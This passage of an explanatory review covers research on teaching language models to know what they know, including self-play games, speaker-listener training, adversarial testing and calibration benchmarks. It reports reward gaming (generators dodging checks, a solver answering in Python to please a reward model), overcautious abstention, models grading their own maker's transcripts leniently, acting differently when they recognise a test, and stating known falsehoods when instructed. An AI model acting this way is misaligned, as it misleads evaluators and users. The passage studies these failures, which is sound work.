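Player 1 does better by searching, whatever player 2 does (0.60 against 0.40, or 0.85 against 0.30). Since player 1 will search, player 2 does better by hedging (0.90 against 0.60). This is the game's only equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither player gains by changing alone. If player 2 searched, it would find the right answer more often than by guessing, but it would also mark a weak answer the same as a strong one, and the asker would choose the weak one half the time.

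More generally, call the success rates after searching a₁ and a₂, with a₁ the larger. Let b be the success rate of a guess and d the cost of a search. Leaving aside exact ties, there is a single equilibrium if and only if at least one of these holds:

a₁ > a₂ + 2d or a₂ < b + d

In that equilibrium, player 1 searches if a₁ > b + d, and otherwise both players hedge. In the example, player 1 searches because 0.9 is more than 0.5.

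The result does not hold when the two search tools are about equally good. If player 2's success rate is 0.85 instead of 0.40, there are two equilibria, and in one of them the better-equipped player hedges. In that equilibrium, the final answer is right 85% of the time instead of 90%, and a hedge no longer indicates that a player has the weaker tool. The filter in the real training compares whole sequences of actions, so with enough games it should favour the better equilibrium. With 32 games per question, random variation would often hide a five-point difference.

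A second problem arises when searching is only slightly more accurate than guessing. If guesses are right 95% of the time and searches 98%, the gain is too small to justify searching, so both players hedge answers that are almost certainly correct. The simplified game doesn't let players answer confidently from memory, so its theorem is about when to search and gives little reason to expect that players will learn to judge their own recall.

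The proof for n players requires the best searcher to lead the rest by n times the search cost, so larger groups need a bigger gap between the best tool and the others. With ten players and a search cost of 0.05, that gap is half the scale. The argument also assumes that the asker trusts the markings. Gemma mostly trusted them before any training, passing on the more confident reply in 80% of the games where it received one answer and one hedge.

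### What Gemma learned

After training, Eisenstein and colleagues tested a single copy of the model that could answer, hedge or search but had no other copies to consult. The training questions came from BioASQ, a biomedical set, and PopQA, which asks about less popular subjects on Wikipedia. The tests included Natural Questions and EntityQuestions, which the model had not trained on.

The table gives results for the copy with Wikipedia search. The untrained model had one worked example of each action in its prompt. The directly labelled model learned to answer when its answer scored above 0.5 against the answer key, and to hedge otherwise.

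| Questions | Untrained, F1 | Untrained, searches | Self-play, F1 | Self-play, searches | Direct labels, F1 | Direct labels, searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.423 | 97.2% | 0.538 | 18.2% | 0.542 | 13.6% |
| PopQA | 0.338 | 99.5% | 0.321 | 48.0% | 0.293 | 18.8% |
| Natural Questions (unseen) | 0.407 | 97.8% | 0.404 | 20.5% | 0.395 | 9.2% |
| EntityQuestions (unseen) | 0.521 | 99.4% | 0.434 | 36.2% | 0.373 | 13.1% |

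The untrained model searched almost every time, even on biomedical questions, where Wikipedia results made its answers worse. Self-play taught it to search far less, with little or no loss of accuracy on three of the four sets. Accuracy fell a lot on the fourth, EntityQuestions, which asks about obscure subjects that usually need a search. The trained model searched more there than on Natural Questions, so some of what it learned carried over, but it still didn't search enough. Training on direct labels gave worse results on both unseen sets.

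To test how well the model could tell what it remembered, the researchers ranked questions by how strongly it favoured answering over hedging, then checked whether its answers from memory were better near the top of the ranking. They call this calibration, but it measures discrimination, because it depends only on the order of the questions. On the two training sets, self-play did much better than the prompt alone and slightly worse than direct labels. On the two unseen sets, all three performed almost equally, so there is little evidence that the game taught Gemma a general ability to tell what it remembers.

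Eisenstein and colleagues had warned that this ability might not emerge, because the helpers have identical memories and can gain an advantage only by searching. Another reason is that the reward scores the text of the final answer, so when nobody knows the answer, a wrong hedge and a confident mistake both score zero. The filter also skips any question on which no sequence of actions averages more than 0.1. As a result, the model never trains on the questions its group most consistently gets wrong, which are the ones it most needs to hedge on. Direct labels do cover those questions, and they come from the same answer key. Penalizing a confident wrong answer at the end of the game might close this gap, but someone would again have to choose the size of the penalty.

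### Passing on a number

With only two markings, a helper can't distinguish 60% confidence from 95%. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show what this can cost with a game in which two players, Alice and Bob, each see part of the evidence. Toss three fair coins and count each as +1 or −1. The probability that "yes" is the right decision is

0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃

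where b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the coins. Alice sees the first and third coins, and Bob sees the second. Suppose they land +1, −1, +1. Alice starts by reporting 70%. Bob combines this with his own coin and reports 55%, from which Alice can work out that his coin is −1. She then gets 45% and correctly switches to "no".

If Alice and Bob exchange only decisions, Alice says "yes". Bob still leans towards "yes" at 55%, so he says it too. Alice would have heard the same reply whichever way Bob's coin had landed, so she learns nothing and stays with "yes". With these numbers, exchanging only decisions leads them to the worse decision a quarter of the time.

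Exchanging probabilities works only if they are accurate. If Bob tends to agree with Alice and reports 75% instead of 55%, she could easily mistake this for the 85% he should report when his coin is +1, and become surer of the wrong decision. Shi and colleagues found a similar problem when language models had to solve a maze that each could see only in part. The models' stated probabilities were often no more useful to a partner than naming a move. Correcting the probabilities with a rule fitted to known right moves consistently improved performance.

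Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, measured how much a model can help its partner by stating its confidence accurately. They trained copies of Qwen3 8B to work in pairs on questions that need several documents. The first copy answers part of the question and passes on its answer with the probability that it is correct. The second then decides whether to search further. The pairs averaged 59.0% accuracy over three question sets. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when the researchers hid the probability and to 49.3% when they replaced it with a random one. Some of that drop may have come from the unfamiliar input, because the second copy had always received a meaningful probability in training.

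However, Fan and colleagues trained the first copy's confidence against an answer key, using a proper scoring rule, and froze that copy before its partner began training, so its confidence didn't come from the partner's success. Their results show that calibrated confidence is valuable to a partner, which is the premise of collaborative self-play. But they didn't test whether a partner's reward is enough to produce calibrated confidence.

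Longer conversations may not be a better source of reward. In *MT-PingEval*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) had models play games in which each player held private information. Several turns of conversation often worked no better than having one model summarise what it knew and the other act immediately.

### A speaker and a listener

Confidence also shows in tone and detail, which a fixed set of markings leaves out. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained a speaker to write answers that a listener would accept when they were right and reject when they were wrong.

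The researchers had one copy of Mistral 7B, the speaker, answer each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times. A second copy, the listener, estimated how likely it was to accept each answer. The researchers told the listener to ignore its own knowledge and removed the answer itself from the text, so that it had to judge by how confident the rest sounded. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected shared the top rank. Right answers that it rejected came next, and wrong answers that it accepted came last. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train the speaker on about 14,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

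The table shows how well the listener's acceptance separated right answers from wrong ones. The middle columns are for speakers trained to prefer right answers without regard to the listener.

| Speaker | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, correctness only | AUROC, LACIE | ECE, untrained | ECE, correctness only | ECE, LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
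| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Both kinds of training used the same answer key, so LACIE's advantage comes from the listener. Mistral's abstention rate rose from 0.8% to 25%, although none of the training examples contained an abstention. These abstentions may account for part of the rise in AUROC, since a listener can easily reject a reply that contains no answer.

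The speaker could have learned tricks that work only on Mistral, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested it on people. Five annotators judged answers to trivia questions, and the researchers left out questions whose answers the annotators already knew. The annotators accepted 32 of the untrained model's 42 wrong answers and 17 of the trained model's 41. They accepted nearly the same number of right answers from each, 31 and 30. Wen and colleagues found the opposite with ordinary human feedback, where training made wrong answers more convincing. LACIE treats persuading a listener of a wrong answer as the worst possible result, and it uses the answer key to identify when that happens.

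LACIE does teach a form of self-knowledge, because the speaker's wording has to vary with its chance of being right. Some of this carried over to questions about common misconceptions, where the share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%, compared with 39% after training on correctness alone. The share of informative answers fell from 99% to 90%. The trained model could also be rude when it was confident. It gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its explanation for dating the attack to December.

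### Writing and catching false claims

In collaborative self-play and LACIE, a speaker gains by being honest with its partner. The roles can also have opposite goals, with one copy trying to fool the other. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts a generator and a detector from the same model. The generator reads a document and writes claims that the document contradicts or doesn't support, and the detector has to spot them.

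The detector judges each false claim ten times. The generator's reward is the share of those attempts that miss the claim, or zero if all ten miss it. For example, if the detector catches a claim three times in ten, the reward is 0.7. This favours claims that are hard, but not impossible, for the detector to catch. The detector then trains on the new claims mixed with faithful ones, and the cycle repeats.

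A generator can exploit this reward by writing something true, which the detector will rarely flag. To prevent that, a claim has to either leave out the known right answer or mention a name that appears in neither the question nor the document. Without these two checks, all ten inspected outputs were faithful to the document, while with them, nine out of ten were false, as intended.

Three rounds raised the F1 of a 7-billion-parameter detector from 70.1 to 74.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, close to GPT-4o's 74.5. In a separate test with a smaller model, the generator had to change between rounds for the detector to keep improving. Against a generator that kept learning, the detector improved from 82.5 to 84.4 over two rounds. Against a fixed generator, it reached 83.3 after one round and then fell to 73.6, presumably because it had little left to learn from the old claims.

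This teaches the detector to read carefully. It is always given the document, so it never has to judge whether it remembers something. The skill could be useful for grading another model's answers, but even a perfect detector could be very overconfident when it answers questions from memory.

### A challenger and a solver

In another family of games, one copy sets problems and another solves them. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start both from the same pretrained model, with no problems or answers from outside. The solver attempts each new problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. If p is the share of attempts that give this answer, the challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetitive problems, is

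1 − 2|p − ½|

The reward is 1 when five of the ten attempts agree, 0.4 when eight do and 0 when all ten do. The solver then trains on problems where between three and seven attempts agreed, earning a point whenever it gives the majority answer.

The challenger learns something close to self-knowledge, since it has to predict which problems a copy of the same starting model will answer inconsistently. But it uses this only to choose problems, not to state its confidence in an answer. The solver learns to answer those problems consistently, whether or not the majority answer is right.

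Accuracy still improved for a while. The average maths score of Qwen3 4B rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then dropped to 46.5 in the fourth. Smaller models peaked sooner. Meanwhile, the problems became harder and the majority answers less reliable. VentureBeat reports that the share of correct majority answers, judged against a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third, and that Huang called this a fundamental problem for the approach. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a similar fall, from 72% to 61%, for VisPlay, a method that trains models to answer questions about images.

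These errors matter more for self-knowledge than for maths scores. The solver can end up giving the same wrong answer consistently, as in He and colleagues' training on majority answers, so a user can't detect the error from disagreement among its answers.

Other versions of self-play use a better check. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model writes and solves programming tasks, and running the code determines the correct answer. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the idea to models that answer questions by searching. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate reward model to score how well a model follows instructions written by its copy. In some runs, one reward model gave code higher scores, and the solver learned to answer most requests in Python.

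*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the challenger a document that the solver can't see. The challenger writes a question and takes the answer from the document, so the solver has to match a real text instead of its own majority vote. In one comparison, Qwen3 4B scored an average of 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them.

SPICE teaches reasoning, but it could also supply data for self-knowledge. The challenger's reward is highest when the solver answers correctly in half its attempts, so the method already measures the solver's success rate on every question. SPICE uses that rate only to set the difficulty, but Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on the same kind of rate.

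### Where new information comes from

Self-play is best known from Go, where DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself. The rules of Go determine who won and everything else there is to discover about the game, so more play produces more true information about it. But no set of rules determines where a minor poet grew up, so if a model never learned this, two copies of it can't find out by debating each other.

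Training with copies of itself can still help a model use information it already has. For example, the model can spend longer on a problem and then be trained to reach the result directly. These gains tend to stop after a few rounds, as they did in R-Zero. Any lasting improvement has to come from more computation on problems the model can check, or from new information. The table shows where each scheme gets its outside information.

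| Scheme | Outside information | Main skill taught |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstein and colleagues' collaborative self-play | Answer key, Wikipedia, PubMed | When to search and when to hedge |
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' LACIE | Answer key for trivia | Sounding confident only when right |
| Yang and colleagues' Hallucination Self-Play | Human-labelled claims, documents, answer key | Checking claims against a document |
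| Huang and colleagues' R-Zero | None | Solving maths problems |
| *Absolute Zero* | Results of running code | Reasoning about programs |
| Liu and colleagues' SPICE | 20,000 documents | Reasoning |
| Kuba and colleagues' Language Self-Play | A separate reward model | Following instructions |

The objection from Go is strong against any scheme meant to teach a model new facts without an outside source, but weaker against training for self-knowledge. There the model has to learn which questions it can answer, and its own attempts are evidence about that. Comparing the attempts with an answer key produces information that neither contains alone. One entry in the key is enough to grade all 32 games on a question, as well as new games after each round of training.

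Without an answer key, copies of a model can find out only where they disagree. Developers could still use those disagreements to decide which facts are worth checking. If many of the model's uncertain conclusions depend on one unknown claim, a person or a search engine could settle that claim, and the copies could work out what follows. This would need little outside information, but it would miss any false claim on which all the copies agreed.

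### Private conventions

Copies that train together might also give their signals meanings that nobody else shares. In the example with success rates of 90% and 30%, the group would get the same reward if "hedge" meant a strong answer and "answer" meant a weak one, as long as the asker knew the code. In collaborative self-play, the prompts define both words and Gemma already followed those definitions most of the time, so training started close to the ordinary meanings. Private meanings would be more likely to develop in a longer run, or in a game that left the signals undefined.

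A milder convention did appear when Eisenstein and colleagues made a small change to the prompt, telling the asker which helper had sent each reply. The asker could learn to trust the PubMed helper on medical questions regardless of how its replies were marked, which weakened the incentive for honest hedging. Search results hardly changed, but the model became much worse at telling which answers it could give from memory, and on the unseen questions it did worse than the untrained model. The final answers alone would hardly have revealed this damage.

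Testing a model with an unfamiliar partner can expose such codes. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used human annotators as that partner. They also kept the listener fixed during training, so the speaker and listener couldn't develop a new code together. Eisenstein and colleagues tested their model alone. That shows whether the model still uses the markings sensibly, but not whether a person would read them correctly.

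### Shared errors

A new partner helps less when every copy believes the same falsehood. Both helpers then answer confidently, their agreement makes the answer look reliable, and the asker passes it on. R-Zero would use that answer as the label. In collaborative self-play, the group earns no reward because the answer doesn't match the answer key, and training can favour games in which a helper searched and found the truth. If neither helper can find the truth by searching, every game scores close to zero, the filter skips the question, and the model stays as confident in the falsehood as before.

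Partners built on different models would share fewer mistakes, though Ding's results suggest that models from different companies still share some. They would also recall different facts, so a helper could earn reward by correctly judging when its recall was better than its partner's, even without a search tool. Identical copies can't offer that incentive, which is a good reason to try collaborative self-play with a mixed group.

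## Can adversarial questioning test self-knowledge before release?

Training can leave a model with false beliefs that it states confidently, and copies of the model can't expose those beliefs by talking to each other. To find them before release, developers could use adversarial self-evaluation, in which the model or a copy of it searches for questions that the model answers confidently and wrongly. The model can write huge numbers of candidate questions, and developers can use outside evidence to determine which answers are wrong.

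No single work that sets out the whole procedure has turned up, so the version here combines parts from several places.

### Where the parts come from

People were looking for confident errors well before chatbots. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, describe a 2015 game, Beat the Machine, that paid players to find websites that a hate-speech classifier confidently misjudged. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) automated the search in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. Their method groups data with similar features and confidence. As a person checks items, it directs more of the remaining checks to groups where errors have turned up. This works when errors cluster, as when a classifier trained on pictures of dark dogs and pale cats confidently labels pale dogs as cats.

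*Self awareness taxonomy and eval suite proposal* suggests quizzing a language model on things it could plausibly know about itself, then comparing its score with its score on similar questions about other models, and with other models' scores on the same questions. These comparisons provide a useful control, but the method doesn't search for failures. *Continuous Adversarial Quality Assurance* calls for constant adversarial pressure on every step by which human values reach a model, so it targets values rather than confidence.

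*Into the Unknown* (Ferdinan, Kocoń and Kazienko, 2024) comes closer. In one version of the method, a model proposes topics and writes a question it predicts it can't answer. It then answers the question once normally and ten more times with random sampling. A program scores how far the samples contradict the first answer, from 0 to 1, and marks the question as unknown if the score is 0.5 or more. For unknown questions, the system looks up the answer and trains the model on it.

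This method only finds questions on which the model's answers disagree, so its intrinsic confidence is already low. If the model repeats the same falsehood in all eleven answers, the method classifies the question as "known", but those are the cases adversarial self-evaluation has to find. Ferdinan and colleagues also note that a model that knows a great deal may struggle to write a question it can't answer.

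### From a question to a confirmed weakness

The first step is to write questions whose answers someone can check. Documents are the safest source because they contain the evidence for the answers. One copy of the model writes questions from a document, and another copy answers them without seeing it.

Next, the model answers each question in a new conversation and states its confidence. Sampling several answers per question also measures its intrinsic confidence. A person, a search engine or another model with access to the document then checks the answers against the evidence, so that the check doesn't rely on the model's memory. The reference answers need to be accurate, because a wrong one can make a correct answer look like an error. If 1% of them are wrong, 10,000 questions will produce up to 100 false alarms, which will look just like the confident mistakes the search is meant to find.

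The search then looks for more failures in material similar to where it found the first ones. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) introduces a version of this called stochastic error ascent. The method questions the model about a batch of paragraphs, retrieves others similar to those that produced errors, and repeats this until the budget runs out. It also records which earlier error led to each new one, so that it can stop following errors that no longer lead to others.

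*Popular but Wrong* (2025) also found that when a model fails to recall the right answer, its wrong answers tend to be names that are more popular than the right one, or that appear more often alongside the subject of the question. The model can be highly confident in these answers. An examiner might therefore ask about poets who grew up in a village and became famous in Leeds.

The search also needs a suitable reward. Maurer and Bennette tested an earlier method that was supposed to find confident errors throughout a dataset, and found that simply checking the least confident predictions scored better by that method's own measure. They instead gave each error a reward that depends on the confidence c behind it:

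reward = log(1/(1 − c))

The reward for finding an error is the natural logarithm of the average number of random checks needed to find one at that confidence level, if the confidence is accurate. That average is 20 checks at 95% confidence and 100 at 99%, so an error earns 3.00 at 95% and 4.61 at 99%. An error at 65% earns 1.05.

Finally, the examiner states the weakness as a general rule, such as "home towns of poets who moved to a big city", and tests the model on new questions that fit it. Without this step, even a long list of embarrassing answers from the search proves very little.

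### Why a list of failures can't measure calibration

Adversarial selection can make a calibrated model look badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers at 95% confidence and 500 of them are wrong, so it is perfectly calibrated. An attacker who sees the graded answers then builds a test set from 400 of the errors and 100 of the correct answers. On this set, the same model has 20% accuracy at 95% confidence.

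A random sample of 500 answers would contain about 25 errors, and rarely fewer than 15 or more than 35. Random sampling works because a question's chance of entering the sample doesn't depend on whether the model got it wrong.

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, compare the errors in a set with the number that the model's confidence predicts:

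standardised discovery ratio = errors found / Σ(1 − confidence)

For the attacker's set, the expected number is 500 × 0.05 = 25, so the ratio is 400/25 = 16. For all 10,000 answers, the ratio is 1. Bennette and colleagues prove that if the expected ratio for a large random sample is above 1, the model is overconfident at some level of confidence. The proof doesn't cover a set found by searching, though they add that a high ratio in such a set still suggests overconfidence.

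What the attack shows depends on when the attacker chose the questions. If the attacker chose them after the answers were marked, it shows nothing, since anyone could build such a set for any model that makes mistakes. If the attacker used the rule about poets to choose the same 500 questions before anyone had checked the answers, the rule predicts errors far better than the model's confidence does. Accuracy is 20% on those 500 questions and 98.9% on the other 9,500, so the model's 95% confidence is right on average only because severe overconfidence on the 500 offsets slight underconfidence on the rest. A model that used the rule could state 20% and 99%, which would lower its Brier score from 0.048 to 0.018. In this case, the attack reveals poor discrimination despite a perfect ECE.

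Even a rule chosen in advance can seem to expose a weakness by luck if the attacker tries enough rules. If a model has a 95% chance of being right on every question and is tested on 1,000 classes of 20 questions each, about 16 classes will contain at least four errors by chance alone, for an accuracy of 80% or less. On new questions from those 16 classes, the model would be right about 95% of the time, while a real weakness would persist. By the formula used earlier for the number of graded answers, roughly 26 new questions are enough to tell 80% accuracy from a claimed 95%, and about 185 are enough to tell 90% from 95%.

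To measure calibration, then, developers need a random sample of users' questions, or classes of question chosen before testing. Attacks can help developers choose those classes, and can also find weaknesses in a model that has already passed a calibration test. Bennette and colleagues first corrected the overall confidence of their image classifiers, so that the errors they found would point to particular weaknesses. They then searched for images whose predicted label changed after an unusually small change to the pixels, given the classifier's confidence, and found errors faster than that confidence predicted.

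Counts of confident errors need the same care, even on a fixed set of questions. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports how often chatbots answered a legal case wrongly with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10. The rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity AI and 6.7% for ChatGPT. The paper describes this rate as a measure of risk, not an estimate of calibration. A calibrated model that answered every case at 93% confidence would still have a rate of 7%. But if a 9 means 90%, a calibrated model can't average more than 10%, so Meta AI was clearly overconfident on these cases.

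### Contradictions

Looking up answers is slow, so an examiner will want a quicker way to decide which ones to check. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked an open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. At least two of these must be wrong, which an examiner could tell without looking up the date. In fact all three are wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

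*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of an Apple on-device model, found that checks of this kind beat the other easily computed signals. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99%, which made it almost useless as a signal. Response length had an AUROC of 0.51 on factual questions and 0.68 on reasoning. Comparing repeated answers raised the AUROC for reasoning to about 0.79, and on factual questions it beat the best single-answer signal by 0.19. A classifier that used only features visible to users scored 0.55 at separating confident right answers from confident wrong ones, so users had little chance of spotting the errors.

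The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues shows how much a consistency check misses. They asked four leading models of the time 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood, and otherwise the model abstained. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's figures for accuracy and for accuracy minus the error rate.

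| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, after the check | Wrong, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

About a third of the first three models' errors survived the questioning, compared with two thirds of Claude's. Claude had already abstained on about a third of the questions, which may have removed most of the errors that a second answer would have contradicted. Contradictory answers give an examiner good reason to distrust the model's first answer, but the examiner still has to check answers that agree.

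### Invented people and works

A question about a poet who never existed doesn't need an answer key, because any biographical detail in the reply is wrong. The kind of question kalomaze used for training can therefore also serve as a test.

The test must also include real but obscure people, whom kalomaze's experiment left out. Suppose a model rejects 95 of 100 invented poets, but also 60 of 100 real ones about whom it could have answered correctly. It has learned to reject rare names, which would look like self-knowledge if the test included only invented poets. Testers also have to confirm that the invented people don't exist. Once the names are public, they can end up in later models' training data, so testers need a steady supply of new ones.

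Even a well-balanced set of questions tests only whether a model can detect that it has nothing to recall, so the questions won't expose false information the model has learned about real people.

### Cross-examination

An examiner can also question the answer itself, most simply by challenging it repeatedly to see whether the model gives in. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) did this with models that reason at length before answering. Their confidence stayed around 93–95% whether they were right or wrong, and its correlation with correctness was only 0.07, too small to rule out chance. Confidence better predicted whether the models would keep their answers. Correct answers with low confidence were the most likely to change under pressure, while those in the top third for confidence changed only 6.2% of the time.

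Abandoning an answer under questioning is therefore a sign of weak commitment to it. It's a sign of error only if the model abandons wrong answers more often than right ones, so the examiner has to challenge both with equal force.

Another approach is to show the model a wrong answer and test whether it rejects it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gave a model wrong answers to 1,929 questions and described them as another candidate's. Some were plausible, some were clearly wrong, and some belonged to a different question. The model readily rejected the clearly wrong ones. When it replaced a planted answer, its replacement was right 83–89% of the time, probably because it could already answer most of these questions correctly. Planted errors make a model look better at catching mistakes than it is, because it can more easily detect an answer that conflicts with what it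 has learned than an error in what it has learned.

A model can also be confident in an answer just because it gave that answer. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a small Qwen model wrongly gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect". The researchers replaced answers like this with the correct one ("politician") or with another plausible but wrong one ("priest"), and both replacements shifted the model's confidence by similar amounts. When an examiner asks a model how sure it is of its own answer, the confidence it reports may therefore mostly reflect the fact that it gave the answer.

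Telling the model to look for faults helps somewhat. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had AI agents estimate the probability that finished programming work would succeed, and in one condition instructed them to search for bugs first.

| Model | ECE, standard review | ECE, bug search | AUROC, standard review | AUROC, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.42 | 0.30 | about 0.55 | 0.55 |
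| Claude | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, the search seems to have lowered confidence generally without making it better at telling good work from bad. Claude did get better at this, and Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57. The search raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. That's cheap for a test before release, but with an AUROC of 0.64, someone else would still have to do most of the sorting.

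### Stating the penalty

All these methods are designed to find particular failures. Open-rubric evaluation instead uses ordinary questions, with the penalty for mistakes stated in the prompt, to test whether a model adjusts its caution to the stakes.

The model has to abstain on the right questions, not just more often as the penalty rises. In a made-up set of 100 questions, a model has a 95% chance of being right on 40, 60% on 30 and 10% on the other 30. The table gives the average total score for a model that follows the threshold rule, one that ignores it, and one that abstains as often as the first but picks those questions at random.

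| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answers given under the rule | Score, follows the rule | Score, always answers | Score, abstains at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 1 | 70 | 42 | 18 | 13 |
| 3 | 40 | 32 | −64 | −26 |
| 9 | 40 | 20 | −310 | −124 |

The first and third models would have identical graphs of abstention against penalty and can be distinguished only by their scores. A calibrated model that follows the rule never has a negative expected score, because it answers only when the expected gain is positive.

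The models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more as the penalty rose, with one exception. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised every score, and the consistency check raised each one further.

| Model | Rule hidden | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
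| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The last column shows that the models had more information about their chances than they used in their first answers. Kalai and colleagues attribute the negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 to strong overconfidence, but the models may also have had sensible confidence and failed to act on it, a failure Wang and colleagues found when models ignored the penalty. The score combines the two failures. That is reasonable for a release test, since a wrong answer does the same harm either way, but developers can't tell from the score which failure they need to fix.

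Stating the rule can also change which model looks better. With no rule in the prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8%, while GPT-5-mini was wrong on 20.8% and abstained on most of the rest. When the prompt said that mistakes would not be penalized, GPT-5-mini guessed too and got 21.8% right, compared with o4-mini's 20.2%, so its earlier abstentions had made it look less knowledgeable than it was.

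The main experiment cost about $2,800, so price is a poor reason to omit such tests. A better objection is that they may not reflect ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and a model might follow a rule in the prompt yet guess freely when the prompt has no such rule. The test also scores answers only as right, wrong or abstain, so it gives no credit for appropriately hedging an answer with "I think".

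### When the examiner shares the mistake

A copy of the model is a convenient examiner, but if it checks answers from memory, it will accept the false beliefs it shares with the model. Checking answers against documents fixes this, but the copy still has no reason to search for documents on a subject where it detects no likely errors.

Copies may also be lenient with each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the general-access and restricted versions of one model, describes a test for this. The model graded transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, and it gave the same transcript a better grade when told that Claude, rather than another company's model, had produced it. The difference was only 0.1 points out of 10, so shared beliefs are probably a bigger problem than favouritism.

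An examiner from another company would share fewer mistakes with the model being tested, but choosing documents at random is a better safeguard because no model decides which subjects to test. A random sample can also be used to estimate how many errors a search missed. If 5% of the answers in a random sample from a pool of 10,000 are wrong, the pool contains about 500 errors, so a search that found 400 missed about 100.

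### Training on the test

Developers will want to fix the failures they find. Ferdinan and colleagues' system does this automatically by training on the answers it looks up. This may correct the facts, but it makes the questions unreliable as a test. Suppose training corrects all 400 errors that an attacker found. Accuracy on the original 10,000 questions rises to 99%, but accuracy on 10,000 new ones may still be close to 95%.

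Training on the attacks can also teach a model to recognise their style. If most of the questions concern obscure poets, the model may learn to hedge about poets, and it will then score much better when the same search is repeated. Developers can guard against this by reserving whole classes of question, and at least one method of attack, for testing only.

### When the model recognises a test

A test predicts a model's behaviour after release only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it does in use. Anthropic uses tools that read its models' internal states to measure how often they notice that they are being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports signs in 43% of audit transcripts that this awareness was connected to a choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.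 Cheema objects that the card barely estimates how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

Those transcripts come from an audit of misbehaviour, so the percentage may be quite different for factual questions. It is also hard to guess how recognising a factual test would change a model's answers. Kalai and colleagues describe language models as always being in exam mode, where guessing is rewarded, but a model that recognised a test of fabrication might hedge more than it does with users. Questions about invented poets are easy to recognise as a trap, and an open rubric makes the test obvious.

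Developers can measure the effect by asking the same questions twice, once as a bare test and once inside an ordinary request, such as help with a school essay. If the model abstains on 30% of the questions in the test and 10% in the essays, its test score is a poor predictor of what users will get. Removing obvious signs of a test would help, but a model may notice others, so the comparison is worth repeating for each release.

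### What developers measure

Anthropic's September 2026 card reports several tests that bear on self-knowledge. One is AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics that the model answers without searching. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention scores 0. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57, slightly below its predecessor Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. It abstained less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

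A net score can't show that difference. A model with 57% right answers and no wrong ones would score 0.57, and so would a model with 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. The breakdown Anthropic publishes beside the score therefore matters more than the score.

A second test, MASK, establishes what a model believes and then checks whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. Mythos 5.1 contradicted its beliefs more often than other recent Claude models. It would claim that the moon landing was faked when the developer's instructions called for it, although its reasoning showed that it knew this was false. Better self-knowledge wouldn't prevent such falsehoods, so it makes sense to test for them separately.

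*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists tests of whether the model resists false premises and tests for "input hallucinations", in which a model makes up the contents of something like a file. OpenAI's card for o4-mini, which Kalai and colleagues cite, reported the model's error rate on SimpleQA as well as its accuracy.

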